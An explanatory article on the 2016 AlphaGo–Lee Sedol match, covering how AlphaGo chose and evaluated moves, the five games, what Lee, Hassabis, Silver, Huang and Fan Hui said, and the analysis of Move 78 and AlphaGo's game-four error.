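# Lee Sedol and DeepMind: what the Go champion, Demis Hassabis and the AlphaGo team have said about each other

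## The people, the program and the five games

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a computer program for the board game Go, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, built the program. No Go champion of Lee's standing had lost a match to a computer before, and most specialists had expected to wait another ten years. Lee and the people behind AlphaGo have commented on one another in public ever since, through Lee's retirement in 2019 and up to a reunion in Seoul in April 2026. Many of their comments concern a single move or a percentage that the program computed, and make little sense without some knowledge of Go and how the program worked.

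### Go and Lee Sedol

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines, with Black going first. Stones never move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds an opposing stone or group captures it and removes it from the board. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent. Under the Chinese rules, which applied in Seoul, a player's score is the number of their stones still on the board plus the empty points those stones enclose. White receives extra points, called komi, for moving second. The komi in Seoul was 7.5 points, and the half point ruled out a draw. Many professional games end before the count because a player who sees no way to win resigns, as happened in all five games in Seoul.

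Go players number the moves of both sides in one sequence, so odd numbers are Black's and even numbers are White's. Two moves from the match are now known by their numbers. Move 37, AlphaGo's nineteenth stone in game two, was a "shoulder hit" (a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre) on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly consider one. Move 78, Lee's thirty-ninth stone in game four, was a wedge between black stones in the centre of the board.

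The methods that worked in chess had not worked as well in Go. *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, gives about 250 possible moves in a typical Go position, compared with 35 in chess, and 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, compared with 10<sup>47</sup> (Plaat, 2026). Go positions were also harder to evaluate. A chess program can estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but nobody had found a rule of thumb for Go that was both quick and good. A stone's effect may also show only a hundred moves later, far beyond what a program can look ahead. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played like strong amateurs.

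Lee, who turned 33 a week before the match, had been a professional since he was twelve and a 9-dan, the highest professional rank, since 2003. He had won 18 international titles, second only to his compatriot Lee Chang-ho's 21. Go has no official world ranking, but Plaat counts him among the four best players of 2016, while Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, presented him as the top player of the past decade. Both can be right, since Plaat's claim is about current form and Hassabis's is about a decade's record, though DeepMind predictably made the larger claim. English-language sources also spell his name Lee Se-dol or Lee Sae Dol; Lee is the family name.

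### The DeepMind side

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its chief executive in 2016 and did most of the talking for the company in Seoul. In August 2026, ENIKOS's *Google* (2026) reported his move to the newly created post of chief scientist. David Silver was the lead researcher and headed the AlphaGo team. Aja Huang, a programmer and strong amateur player, had worked on computer Go for years, and in 2010 he co-wrote a paper on how a Go program should allocate its time. He sat across the board from Lee for all five games in Seoul but chose none of the moves. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, he placed AlphaGo's stones and passed Lee's replies back to the program.

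Fan Hui was born in China and moved to France in 2000. He held the professional rank of 2-dan and was European champion three years running. DeepMind invited him to its London office for a private match on 5–9 October 2015. AlphaGo won all five formal games, though Fan won two of five faster informal ones. It was the first time a professional had lost such a match to a program. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced the result on 27 January 2016, together with the plan to play Lee. Fan then worked with the team. He studied AlphaGo's data at DeepMind after the Seoul match and co-authored the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games. His praise for the program's moves is well informed, but he was a collaborator as well as a beaten opponent.

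Lee also had to judge the program from the October games. He put it at the top of the amateur ranks and thought he could give it a head start of one or two stones. His statement about the challenge was more careful. In the full text, which appears in the British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*, Lee called the program "surprisingly strong and getting stronger" and said he was confident of winning "at least this time". Silver and Hassabis joined two of his sentences in their announcement and left out both phrases, which made him sound simply sure of winning.

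### How AlphaGo chose a move

Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026) that DeepMind built AlphaGo from "fairly standard pieces", and Plaat likewise finds no single new invention in it. The novelty was how well the pieces worked together. The three main pieces are the policy network, the value network and the tree search. The policy network takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability of being played. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. Both are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose many adjustable numbers the computer sets by working through examples. The tree search explores possible continuations, using the two networks to choose which ones to follow and to evaluate the resulting positions.

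Suppose it is AlphaGo's turn. The program runs a great many simulations, and each one starts from the position on the board and follows a line of moves into the future. At every step along the line it takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that included the move, and it never exceeds 1. P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, and n is the number of those that then tried the move. DeepMind set the constant c to 5 in the version it published. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that look plausible but that few simulations have tried.

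The search can heavily favor some moves over others. After 10,000 simulations, an untried move with a probability of 40% would have a bonus of 200, too large for any average result to outweigh, so in practice the search tries such moves almost at once. If about 5,000 of those simulations had visited the move, its bonus would be only 0.04, and whether the search kept choosing it would depend mainly on its results. An untried move with a probability of one in 10,000 would have a bonus of only 0.05 after the same 10,000 simulations, so it may go unexplored for a very long time, however good it is.

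When a simulation reaches the edge of what the program has already explored, the program evaluates the position there. AlphaGo made two evaluations and, in the published version, averaged them with equal weight. One came from the value network and the other from a playout, in which the program quickly finished the game using a much cruder move-picker. According to Plaat, that move-picker took two millionths of a second per move, 1,500 times less than the policy network, and matched the human expert's choice 24% of the time, compared with 57% for the policy network. The program then works back along the line of moves, updating the averages and visit counts with the combined evaluation. When time is up, it plays the move that has done best in the simulations.

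This search is highly selective. Hassabis said that in Seoul AlphaGo examined 10,000 positions a second. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million a second.

The search also produces a win rate, a running estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning, which DeepMind's staff followed on their screens and have often cited since. AlphaGo played to maximise this number, regardless of the margin of victory. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Human players usually regard a move that gives away points as a mistake, but it need not be one for a program that is comfortably ahead.

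### How DeepMind trained it

DeepMind first trained the policy network on human games, using 160,000 from KGS, an internet Go server, to teach it to predict the next move in some 30 million positions. Silver and Hassabis describe the players as human experts, and Plaat calls the games "grandmaster" games, which overstates the players' strength. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) more exactly gives their ranks as 6 to 9 dan on the server, a scale separate from the professional one. Most were strong amateurs. The trained network predicted the move played 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%.

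In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. The improved network won 80% of its games against the one trained only on human games. DeepMind then used it to generate 30 million positions, each from a different game, recorded who won each game, and trained the value network to predict the winner.

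According to Plaat, DeepMind used the weaker policy network, trained only on human games, inside the tree search. This is easy to miss in DeepMind's own popular description, which emphasises the strategies AlphaGo discovered for itself. The researchers guessed that this network proposes a wider range of moves, whereas the self-play network tends to concentrate on a single move; Plaat still finds the choice surprising. Because the search used the network trained on human games, P in the formula above is roughly the chance that a strong human would play the move. Dean recounts that DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at one in 10,000. That figure measures how unusual the move was; the search and the value network had to establish whether it was good.

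This describes the program as DeepMind published it in January 2016, but the version that played Lee was stronger. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, report how much the program improved before the match from automatic tuning of its search settings alone. A newly tuned version won 63.2% of its games against the untuned version in one round of development and 64.4% in another. They also developed a schedule for allocating time under the Seoul rules, with the longest searches around move 150. AlphaGo with this schedule won 66.5% of its games against a version that spent a fixed 30 seconds on every move. Gains against other versions of AlphaGo don't translate directly into strength against a human, but they do suggest that Lee had prepared for a weaker opponent than the one he faced.

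### The match

The games took place at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul, starting at one in the afternoon, with live commentary online. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. A player lost a period only by taking more than 60 seconds over a move. There was no handicap. DeepMind offered a million dollars to the winner and promised the money to UNICEF, science education charities and Go organisations if AlphaGo won. Lee received $150,000 for playing and $20,000 for the game he won. The players were to complete all five games even if one side had already won three.

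| Game | Date (March 2016) | Black | White | Moves | Winner, by resignation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Lee | AlphaGo | 186 | AlphaGo |
| 2 | 10 | AlphaGo | Lee | 211 | AlphaGo |
| 3 | 12 | Lee | AlphaGo | 176 | AlphaGo |
| 4 | 13 | AlphaGo | Lee | 180 | Lee |
| 5 | 15 | Lee | AlphaGo | 280 | AlphaGo |

The players alternated colours through game four. Under the rules, the colours for game five were to be drawn by lot, but Lee, having just won with White, asked for Black, and Hassabis agreed.

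In game one AlphaGo started a fight early, a change from its calmer play against Fan, and Lee resigned with almost half an hour left on his clock. Move 37 came in game two. The professional commentators could not tell who was ahead for most of that game, but according to the British Go Association, Lee was more than ten points behind when he resigned. In game three he attacked, first by building a large framework in which he hoped to trap AlphaGo's white stones and later by starting an all-or-nothing fight inside its territory. Both attacks failed, and his third loss decided the five-game match.

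Game four repeated the first eleven moves of game two. AlphaGo built up a large area in the centre and held a strong position until Lee broke into it with Move 78. The program replied with a mistake and never recovered.

Game five was the closest. AlphaGo went wrong early in the bottom right corner. Hassabis's match page leaves open whether the move there was an error or "a creative and effective new move". The British Go Association calls it a clear mistake and cites an estimate by Michael Redmond, the American 9-dan who commentated in English, that it lost AlphaGo about five points. Lee lost his lead and resigned when he was about two and a half points behind. Both players were in overtime by then, and no remaining move was worth more than half a point.

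## What Lee and Hassabis said during the match

### Before the first game

On 22 February 2016, at a press conference in Seoul that Hassabis joined by video from London, Lee predicted that he would win the match 5–0 or 4–1. Youkyung Lee (2016) of the Associated Press reported Lee Sedol's reasons in *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*. He thought AlphaGo had played slightly below his level in October and had not had enough time to improve since. He added that in a year or two the result would be very hard to guess.

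Most of his colleagues agreed with him. In the press release that Google DeepMind (2016) issued that day, Lee Chang-ho and the young Chinese champion Ke Jie both expected Lee Sedol to win. Yoo Changhyuk, head coach of the Korean team, said Lee would win easily if AlphaGo still played as it had against Fan Hui, but he did not know how much it had improved since. Lee did not know either, and his forecast depended on it. DeepMind put the odds at 50:50, according to a question that the organisers expected reporters to ask.

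On 8 March, the day before the first game, Hassabis explained to some 300 journalists how AlphaGo worked. Lee then lowered his forecast, saying that the program might imitate human intuition to some extent and that he was unlikely to win 5–0. Translations differ on how much he conceded. Yoon (2016), in *Human-AI showdown begins 1 p.m*, quotes him as saying that he might lose "a game" through human error, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo* reports that he was still confident of winning the match. Youkyung Lee (2016), in *Go master*, quotes only "I could lose" and takes it as an admission that he might lose the whole match. The two Korean papers support each other, so the milder version is probably closer to what he meant.

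Lee said that against a person he could read the opponent's energy, but that playing AlphaGo might feel like playing alone. He had been preparing by imagining the games in his head for an hour or two at a time. Hassabis said AlphaGo's main advantage was that it would never get tired and could not be intimidated. Lee expected machines to beat humans eventually, but said this would not destroy the value of Go, because a computer does not understand the game's beauty.

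Five days before AlphaGo lost a game, reporters asked Hassabis about its weaknesses. He said it might have some that DeepMind did not know about, and he described the match as a test. "We will see how the system copes with a genius like Lee," Korea JoongAng Daily quotes him as saying.

### Was the match fair?

At the end of the February press release, DeepMind's staff listed some questions they expected about fairness: why the match would use Chinese rules, whether these put Lee at a disadvantage, and whether DeepMind had set the terms to favour AlphaGo.

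The larger imbalance was in information. Anyone could study the games Lee had played in public over two decades, while he had only AlphaGo's October games against Fan Hui. Hassabis said on 8 March that AlphaGo would not change during the match, because a handful of games is very little data and the system needs several thousand to improve. If so, DeepMind would have gained little by training it on Lee's games in particular, since few professionals play several thousand serious games in a career.

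Hassabis's point does not address Lee's shortage of material on AlphaGo. Lee had not seen the new version before the match and could learn about it only by playing, but the first three games decided the match. The program did not change between games, which helped him because what he learned in one game still applied in later ones.

### The three defeats

After game one Lee said he was shocked and had not expected to lose. English reports differ on what else he said. *Computer draws first blood in clash with Go grandmaster* (2016), from the news agency AFP, quotes him as saying that AlphaGo made moves "no human would ever make". The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player* reports that he had not known it would play "in such a perfect manner". He may well have made both remarks, but the first is about how strange the moves were and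 the second about how good they were, so each report gives a different idea of what surprised him.

Hassabis announced the win on Twitter, comparing it to a moon landing and adding "Respect to the amazing Lee Sedol too" (American Go E-Journal, *AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Match*, 2016). The next morning, Byford interviewed him for the technology site The Verge and asked what the team had learned (*DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on how AI will shape the future*). Hassabis began to say that AlphaGo was further along than they had expected, then corrected himself to "as far as we'd hoped". He said that Lee was "famed for creative fighting" and that AlphaGo had played him at his own game.

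Hassabis also said that the team had thought the match was 50-50 and that this was "still probably right". But AlphaGo had already won the first game. If each remaining game were a coin toss, it would win at least two of the four, and so the match, 69% of the time. Hassabis may have stuck to 50-50 because he expected Lee to come back with a new strategy, but it was also the polite thing to say about an opponent who had to play again that afternoon.

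Both men called themselves speechless after game two. Lee said it had been a clear loss and that he had never felt he was leading. According to the British Go Association, he called AlphaGo's play near-perfect and, asked about its weaknesses, said he obviously hadn't managed to find any. He now aimed to win at least one game. Hassabis called the game a testament to Lee's "incredible skills" and was pleased that AlphaGo had played surprising and beautiful moves, "according to the commentators". He plays Go himself but left the judgment of their beauty to professionals. He also admitted that the team had not been very confident towards the end, because the commentators kept changing their minds about who was ahead while AlphaGo's estimate of its chances kept rising.

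Lee opened the press conference after game three by apologizing for the result, for the quality of his play and for disappointing so many people. He said he "kind of felt powerless". VentureBeat's *Go board game champion Lee Sedol apologizes for losing to Google's AI* has the fullest English text. Lee said he could not have won the first game even if he had played it again, because he had misjudged AlphaGo. He called the second game the decisive one, in which the opening went as he had intended but he missed several chances. In the third, he said, he was under more pressure than he had ever known and could not overcome it. Two days earlier, his view of game two had been that he was never ahead. He now thought he might have won it, perhaps because he had since found the missed chances.

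GBH's *Going, Going, Gone* (2016) makes clear that Lee spoke Korean and that his English words came from an interpreter. This matters most for his apology. VOA's *Google Software Wins Series Against Go World Champion* (2016) reports that he apologised for a "powerless display" and then said that he felt powerless. The first phrase describes his play and the second his state of mind, but they may be two translations of one sentence. In *AlphaGo wins third consecutive victory*, Park Si-soo and Lee Han-soo (2016) report Lee Sedol as saying that he probably could not beat AlphaGo even if he went back and played again. This sounds like a general surrender because they leave out that he was talking about game one. They also quote him as expecting to find AlphaGo's weak points in the two remaining games.

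The best-known line from that evening varies less between reports. GBH quotes Lee as calling the loss "Lee Sedol's defeat" and "not the defeat of human beings"; VOA's wording differs but means the same. By describing the loss as his own, Lee left open whether another player could win.

Hassabis told the same press conference that "we are a bit stunned and speechless". *Game over! Computer wins series against Go champion* (2016), AFP's report, describes him smiling as he said it, and there the words read as a reaction to AlphaGo's victory. GeekWire continues the quotation with "Lee Sedol put up an incredible fight again" and reports that he praised Lee's huge ko fight, a struggle in which the players take turns capturing at the same spot. Park and Lee quote him as "stunned and astonished" by how Lee Sedol had countered AlphaGo early in the game. Hassabis spoke English, so that wording was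 probably translated into Korean and back. GeekWire and the British Go Association both connect the remark with the fight on the board, which makes it a compliment to Lee Sedol as well as an expression of joy.

Hassabis also said he found it amazing that Lee could keep up with a program that evaluates 10,000 positions a second. Before the match, he had made the opposite point about AlphaGo's search, that it needed to look at far fewer positions than Deep Blue. Both comparisons are fair and reflect well on AlphaGo. The number is small for a computer, which shows how efficient the program is, but enormous for a human, which makes Lee's resistance look impressive.

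### The win and the request for Black

Reporters gave Lee a standing ovation when he came into the press conference after game four. "I would not exchange today's win with anything else in the world," he said, in the version published by the news site beSUCCESS, adding that nobody had ever congratulated him so much for winning a single game. He also joked about his forecast. *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'* (Lee Han-soo and Park Si-soo, 2017) reports that he recalled saying he would win every game or lose just one. He said that losing this game after winning the first three would have hurt his reputation, but winning it after three losses made him very happy.

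*Lee scores first victory against AlphaGo* (Janjevic, 2016) reports that Lee now named two weaknesses: AlphaGo had more trouble when it played Black, and it responded badly to unexpected moves. The evidence for the first was thin, since AlphaGo had played Black only twice against him, winning once and losing once. Fan Hui, who had access to the program's data, later wrote that it "prefers White", but with 7.5 points of komi this may only mean that it rated White's position slightly better at the start. The evidence for the second came from a single game, though a striking one, and DeepMind's analysis of Move 78 would soon bear on it.

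Hassabis congratulated Lee and said that he had been too strong for AlphaGo that day. He said the program had rated its position highly mid-game, but Lee's "fantastic play" had then pressured it into mistakes. The team was "very happy", he said, because it had come to Seoul to find AlphaGo's limits, and "we need a creative genius like Lee Se-dol" to expose its problems. This wording comes from Lee and Park, whose run-on sentences read like a transcript of live speech. beSUCCESS, whose tidier statements look prepared for the press, attributes the remark about needing "a creative genius" to DeepMind's David Silver. Both men may have used the phrase, or one outlet may have mixed them up.

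Silver said AlphaGo might have gaps in its knowledge because it had learned largely by playing against itself. The team needed a very strong opponent to expose them, he explained, because they were hard to find with internal tests alone.

The praise gave Lee credit for the win when people could have put it down to a computer error, and it let DeepMind present the loss as what it had come for. Hassabis had talked about unknown weaknesses on 8 March, so he was not making this up after the event, and Silver's argument is a good one. But the defeat was easy to welcome because AlphaGo had already won the match. It is hard to imagine the team being "very happy" about a loss that made the score 2–2.

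At the same press conference Lee asked to play Black in the final game. He had just said that AlphaGo was weaker with Black, so he was offering it the colour it played better. In *Game 5*, a commentary with analysis by the Chinese professionals Gu and Zhou, Fan writes that Lee had already won with White and wanted to prove that he could do it with Black too. His "courageous spirit deeply moved the team". Fan was with the team in Seoul and is a good witness to its mood, though he was writing for DeepMind. The request also made sporting sense, which Fan does not discuss. Lee had already lost the match, and a second win with White would not have shown whether he could beat AlphaGo when it had its stronger colour.

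### The last game and the closing press conference

Hassabis was "kind of speechless" again after game five, which he called the most mind-blowing game so far. He said AlphaGo seemed to have made quite a big mistake early on but had got back into the game for an incredibly close finish. The figures in Fan's commentary, however, show no comeback, because AlphaGo was ahead by its own estimate at every point they cover. Its estimated win rate was 56% after move 26 and barely changed when it let a group of its own stones die, the apparent blunder that the commentators discussed. The estimate passed 70% by move 68 and reached 84% at move 90 and 92% at move 144.

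The team had good reason to distrust a high win rate, because two days earlier AlphaGo had also rated its position highly and then lost. The commentators were telling them that the program had gone wrong, so Hassabis was not necessarily exaggerating the tension.

Fan, watching from close by, saw Lee take off his watch early in the game, his hands shaking badly. Later Lee made a cautious move where Fan thought he would have played more boldly nine times out of ten. Fan attributes this mainly to overconfidence after capturing AlphaGo's stones, but adds that the program's "constant, unfeeling rhythm" easily unnerves a human opponent. Lee said afterwards that humans are no match for a machine in psychological factors and concentration, an advantage Hassabis had claimed for AlphaGo before the match.

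Lee Sedol and Hassabis disagreed about how strong AlphaGo was. "I don't necessarily think AlphaGo is superior to me," Lee Sedol said, according to Youkyung Lee (2016), in *Human Go champ says machine not superior despite 1:4 defeat*. He believed that humans could still do more against it, and repeated that the defeat showed his own weaknesses rather than humanity's. Janjevic (2016), in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*, quotes him as saying that AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans". The first version compares AlphaGo with Lee Sedol and the second with humans in general, but he seems to have meant both. The British Go Association, whose version is close to the first, notes that the sound partly failed while he was speaking, so the English record of this answer may have gaps.

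Lee's view was reasonable at the time, though after a 4–1 defeat it may sound like pride. The website Go Ratings ranked AlphaGo fourth in the world that week, behind three human players and just ahead of Lee. Ke Jie gave himself a 60% chance of beating it. But in May 2017 a newer version of AlphaGo beat Ke 3–0. Lee's February forecast had been wrong about the March match, but he was right that a year or two would change everything.

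### Hassabis's post of 16 March

The day after the match, Hassabis published *What we learned in Seoul with AlphaGo* on Google's blog. "To everyone's surprise, including ours," he wrote, AlphaGo had won four of the five games. That surprise fits the 50-50 forecast. If every game were a coin toss, AlphaGo would win at least four of five only 19% of the time, so the team could have hoped to win the match and still have been surprised by the score.

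Hassabis credited Lee and AlphaGo with a brilliant move each, Lee's Move 78 and AlphaGo's Move 37. He wrote that each move had a one in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. One lesson he drew was that AlphaGo could find solutions that people have learned to avoid or would never consider, which was promising for problems outside Go. Another was that AlphaGo was "really a human achievement", although the press had billed the match as man against machine. This softens Lee's defeat, since humans won either way, but it also gives the credit for the victory to AlphaGo's makers instead of the program. Hassabis cautioned that machines were still a long way from the full range of human intellectual abilities.

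At the end of the post, Hassabis wrote that DeepMind had wanted to find AlphaGo's limits and that "the genius of Lee Sedol did that brilliantly". The Korean version, which he also signed, describes the result as a surprise to everyone, with no equivalent of "including ours". It praises Lee for amazing games that lived up to his name as a genius, but it mentions the wish to test AlphaGo in a separate sentence and doesn't credit his genius with testing the program. In both versions, Hassabis promised that the team would spend the next few weeks studying the games in detail.

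## How DeepMind explained Move 78 and its only defeat

### From Move 78 to move 87

Since game two, Lee had followed the same plan of taking territory early, letting AlphaGo build a large area in the centre, and jumping into it late. Michael Redmond compared this with the play of Honinbo Shuwa, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, as his co-commentator Garlock (2016) recorded in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. The plan had not worked before game four. In that game AlphaGo, playing Black, was again ahead by its own estimate when Lee placed Move 78 at L11 (column L, row 11), diagonally next to the centre point. AlphaGo replied on the centre point, K10.

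During the game, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo "thought it was doing well, but got confused on move 87", adding "We are in trouble now" (quoted in *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI*, 2016). He then corrected himself, saying that AlphaGo had gone wrong at move 79 and "only came to that realisation" about eight moves later. NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes a third message, in which he explained that "thought" and "realisation" just meant the output of the value network: "It was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87."

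The third message, which is the most precise, means that AlphaGo played three more moves (81, 83 and 85) after its mistake before its estimate collapsed.

In the online Go forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a contributor called yoyoma, citing a chart of the thinking times, noted that AlphaGo took its usual minute or so over move 79 and longer over move 87. The sudden change in its own estimate apparently slowed the program down, whereas the unexpected wedge had not. This fits the published design, in which AlphaGo searches longer when the move it has examined most is not the one with the best results.

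Silver said four years later that after the collapse AlphaGo "started to behave rather oddly". Because the program maximised only its chance of winning, it treated narrow and heavy losses alike. Once behind, it could lose points on moves that would work only if Lee blundered.

### What "one in 10,000" means

In his post on Google's blog, Hassabis attributed the one in 10,000 estimate for Move 37 to "our data" and gave the same figure for Move 78. The figure is rounded and almost certainly came from the policy network. Uberdude, another contributor to the forum thread, recalled an interview in which Hassabis put the chance of Move 78 at less than one in 10,000. Because the network was trained on strong amateurs' games, a 9-dan who is behind and looking for complications may well choose such a move more often than that estimate implies.

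The estimate mattered during the game because AlphaGo's search uses it to decide which moves to explore. In the search formula, which Silver and his co-authors published in *Nature* in 2016, the bonus for a move is c × P × √N / (1 + n), so a low probability P keeps the bonus small.

Suppose that 10,000 simulations have reached the position before Lee's move, and that all his possible moves have the same average result. The wedge, with P = 0.0001 and no visits, has a bonus of 0.05. An ordinary move with P = 0.3 and 3,000 visits has a bonus of 5 × 0.3 × 100 / 3,001, which is also about 0.05. The search would try the ordinary move about 3,000 times before it tried the wedge once. More simulations would not change this proportion, because c and √N are the same for both moves and cancel out, so each move's share of the visits follows its P as long as the average results stay equal.

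AlphaGo also reuses its search from one turn to the next. If the opponent plays a move that the program has already examined, AlphaGo keeps all the simulations that followed that move. The day after the game, Uberdude suggested that this had put AlphaGo at a disadvantage, since it would have had many simulations saved for the moves it expected and hardly any for the wedge.

The low probability of Move 78 explains why AlphaGo was unprepared, but not fully why it answered wrongly. Once Lee had played the wedge, its low probability no longer limited the search. AlphaGo spent about a minute on its reply but still chose K10, and its value network didn't register the damage until move 87. Because of this, yoyoma thought it very unlikely that more time on move 79 would have helped.

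The reply AlphaGo missed may not have been obscure, either. Several contributors favoured L10, which threatens to capture the wedge immediately, and two said this kind of reply was their first instinct. If they were right, a network that imitates strong amateurs should have suggested L10, and the fault lay in how AlphaGo evaluated the positions that followed.

Move 37 supports this reading. It had the same low probability, but AlphaGo's search still chose it, presumably because the first few simulations that tried it gave good results. The wedge probably did not do well in its first simulations. Even after it was played, the value network gave Black about a 70% chance of winning, so a brief search of the move beforehand would hardly have shown the danger.

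### The accounts of Silver, Huang and Fan Hui

In the statement that beSUCCESS published after the defeat, Silver spoke in general terms of "holes in its knowledge". He was much more specific in a 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Silver*. He said the team had established before the match that AlphaGo developed a "delusion" in around one game in five. This was a hole in its knowledge that kept it from fully understanding the position and persisted for tens of moves. He said AlphaGo seemed to play far beyond any human when it had no delusions, but "the opposite was true" when it did.

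Silver also recalled that just before the match, everyone on the team held up one finger for each game they expected AlphaGo to win. The guesses varied widely. He held up four, a forecast he described as "based purely on data".

The arithmetic supports him. If AlphaGo has a delusion in one game in five, loses every such game and wins all the others, the most likely score is 4–1, at 41%, followed by 5–0, at 33%. But on the same assumptions AlphaGo would win the match 94% of the time, and Hassabis told a reporter after game one that the team had thought its chances were 50-50. Perhaps Silver's colleagues doubted that AlphaGo would do as well against Lee as it had in internal testing, which would also explain the spread of fingers. Silver was also telling the story four years after he had learned the score.

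Silver's two accounts are compatible, because a team can know how often its program fails without knowing which positions will make it fail. In March 2016 the public heard that Lee had exposed a weakness that internal tests had trouble finding. But by Silver's later account, the team went to Seoul expecting a failure of this kind in about one of the five games, and Lee's achievement was to steer the game into one.

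Aja Huang discussed the cause in a lecture at a computer games conference in Leiden on 29 June 2016. Contributors to another forum thread, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed* (wineandgolover, 2016), copied out the text of his slide on game four. The slide lists two possible explanations, each with a question mark. One is a horizon effect, meaning that the answer was too deep in the tree for the search to reach. The other is a weakness of the value network, which had seen too few similar positions in training.

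Both probably contributed. With a better value network, AlphaGo would not have had to search as deeply to find the answer. The horizon effect accounts well for the delay until move 87, because each move played brought the outcome of the sequence closer, until the search could reach it. More than three months after the game, one of the program's main developers still had question marks on his slide. An engineer cannot trace a neural network's error to a line of code, so the team had to reason backwards from its behaviour, much as Redmond did.

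Fan Hui studied AlphaGo's data for the commentaries on all five games that DeepMind published in September 2016. In *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016), he praises AlphaGo's "great open-mindedness" and its freedom from human biases. AlphaGo's estimated win rate held steady during its apparent blunder in game five, and Fan concluded in his commentary on that game that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4".

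A steady win-rate estimate is weak evidence on its own, because in game four the estimate was also high after move 79, when AlphaGo had already made its mistake. Better evidence for Fan's conclusion came later in game five, when the estimate kept rising and AlphaGo won.

The team could not know this during the game. According to Silver, they were convinced that AlphaGo was suffering from another delusion, and saw only in the last few moves that it had been right. He concluded that "you have to have faith in your systems" once they exceed your own ability. Game five supports him, but the same faith would have been misplaced in game four, two days earlier. In both games, the team weren't strong enough at Go to check AlphaGo's high estimate of its winning chances.

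### Was the move as good as people said?

Redmond first called Move 78 "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win. Garlock reports that by the next day, after reviewing the game carefully, Redmond was convinced the move "didn't actually work", although it had somehow prompted AlphaGo's fatal mistake. DeepMind's researchers were also puzzled, and went through the key points with him on the evening after the game and again over breakfast.

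Other professionals were divided. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a thread started by apetresc (2016), one contributor who had watched parts of the American Go Association's commentary reported that the professionals Kim Myungwan and Haylee could not make the move work if Black answered correctly. He also said that Gu Li had called it a divine move. Another user had heard that Gu and Ke Jie had both found variations that favoured Lee. These are second-hand reports from the first days after the game, when nobody had a stronger program to consult.

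KataGo, an open-source program released in 2019, is much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. The review site AI Sensei used it to examine the game in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) and concluded that KataGo "would remain calm and keep a comfortable lead" after Move 78. The site was promoting its own engine and published no figures with that remark, but the result agrees with Redmond's analysis that Black could have answered the wedge and stayed ahead.

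So Move 78 did not win by force, and AlphaGo lost the game through its mistake at move 79. Lee was behind and could not have won against correct play, so the best he could do was set a problem that AlphaGo would get wrong. He did that against a program that had already beaten him three times, and professionals needed a day of analysis to find the flaw in his move. It is fair to call the move brilliant because it was his best practical chance, but it did not refute AlphaGo's position.

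DeepMind's emphasis has shifted from AlphaGo's mistake to Lee's brilliance. During the game, Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo had made a mistake on move 79. At the press conference, he said that Lee's play had pressured the program into mistakes, a change that yoyoma attributed to public relations. Hassabis's page on the match still mentions both the brilliant move and the mistake that followed, attributing these judgments to the commentators. Google DeepMind's current website uses the nickname "God's Touch" for Move 78 and calls it "just as unlikely and inventive" as Move 37, but that passage doesn't mention move 79. The comparison is generous to Lee, and it also suits the company because it shifts attention from the program's error to a pair of inspired moves.

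### Did DeepMind fix the weakness?

Huang's slide in Leiden ended, "Anyway, the problem is fixed in the latest version!" According to yoyoma's notes on the video, Huang said that the current AlphaGo played correctly after Move 78, and the team seemed to have achieved this mostly by training it further. Leiden University's *The power of AlphaGo is in the use of neural networks* (2016) confirms the date and setting of the lecture but does not mention the fix. Some forum users connected the fix with a rumour that the newest version could give a four-stone head start to the version that played Lee. Yoyoma pointed out that the rumour probably came from a graph comparing the Seoul version with the one that had played Fan Hui, which put the Seoul version three to four stones ahead.

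A correct answer in one position shows only that DeepMind had fixed the network's play in that position. Someone in Leiden asked how many more weaknesses like the one in game four the network had.

In 2020, Silver said that errors had entered AlphaGo through the human games, the search and the algorithm itself, and that the only remedy was to let the system find and correct its own mistakes through more self-play. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, beat an earlier AlphaGo by 100 games to none. Asked whether correcting some errors opens up others, Silver said that it does. He argued that self-improvement still leads to perfect play in a two-player game, provided that the program can store every position in a table. But Go has far too many positions for any such table, so a program has to generalise from a tiny fraction of them, and the guarantee no longer applies.

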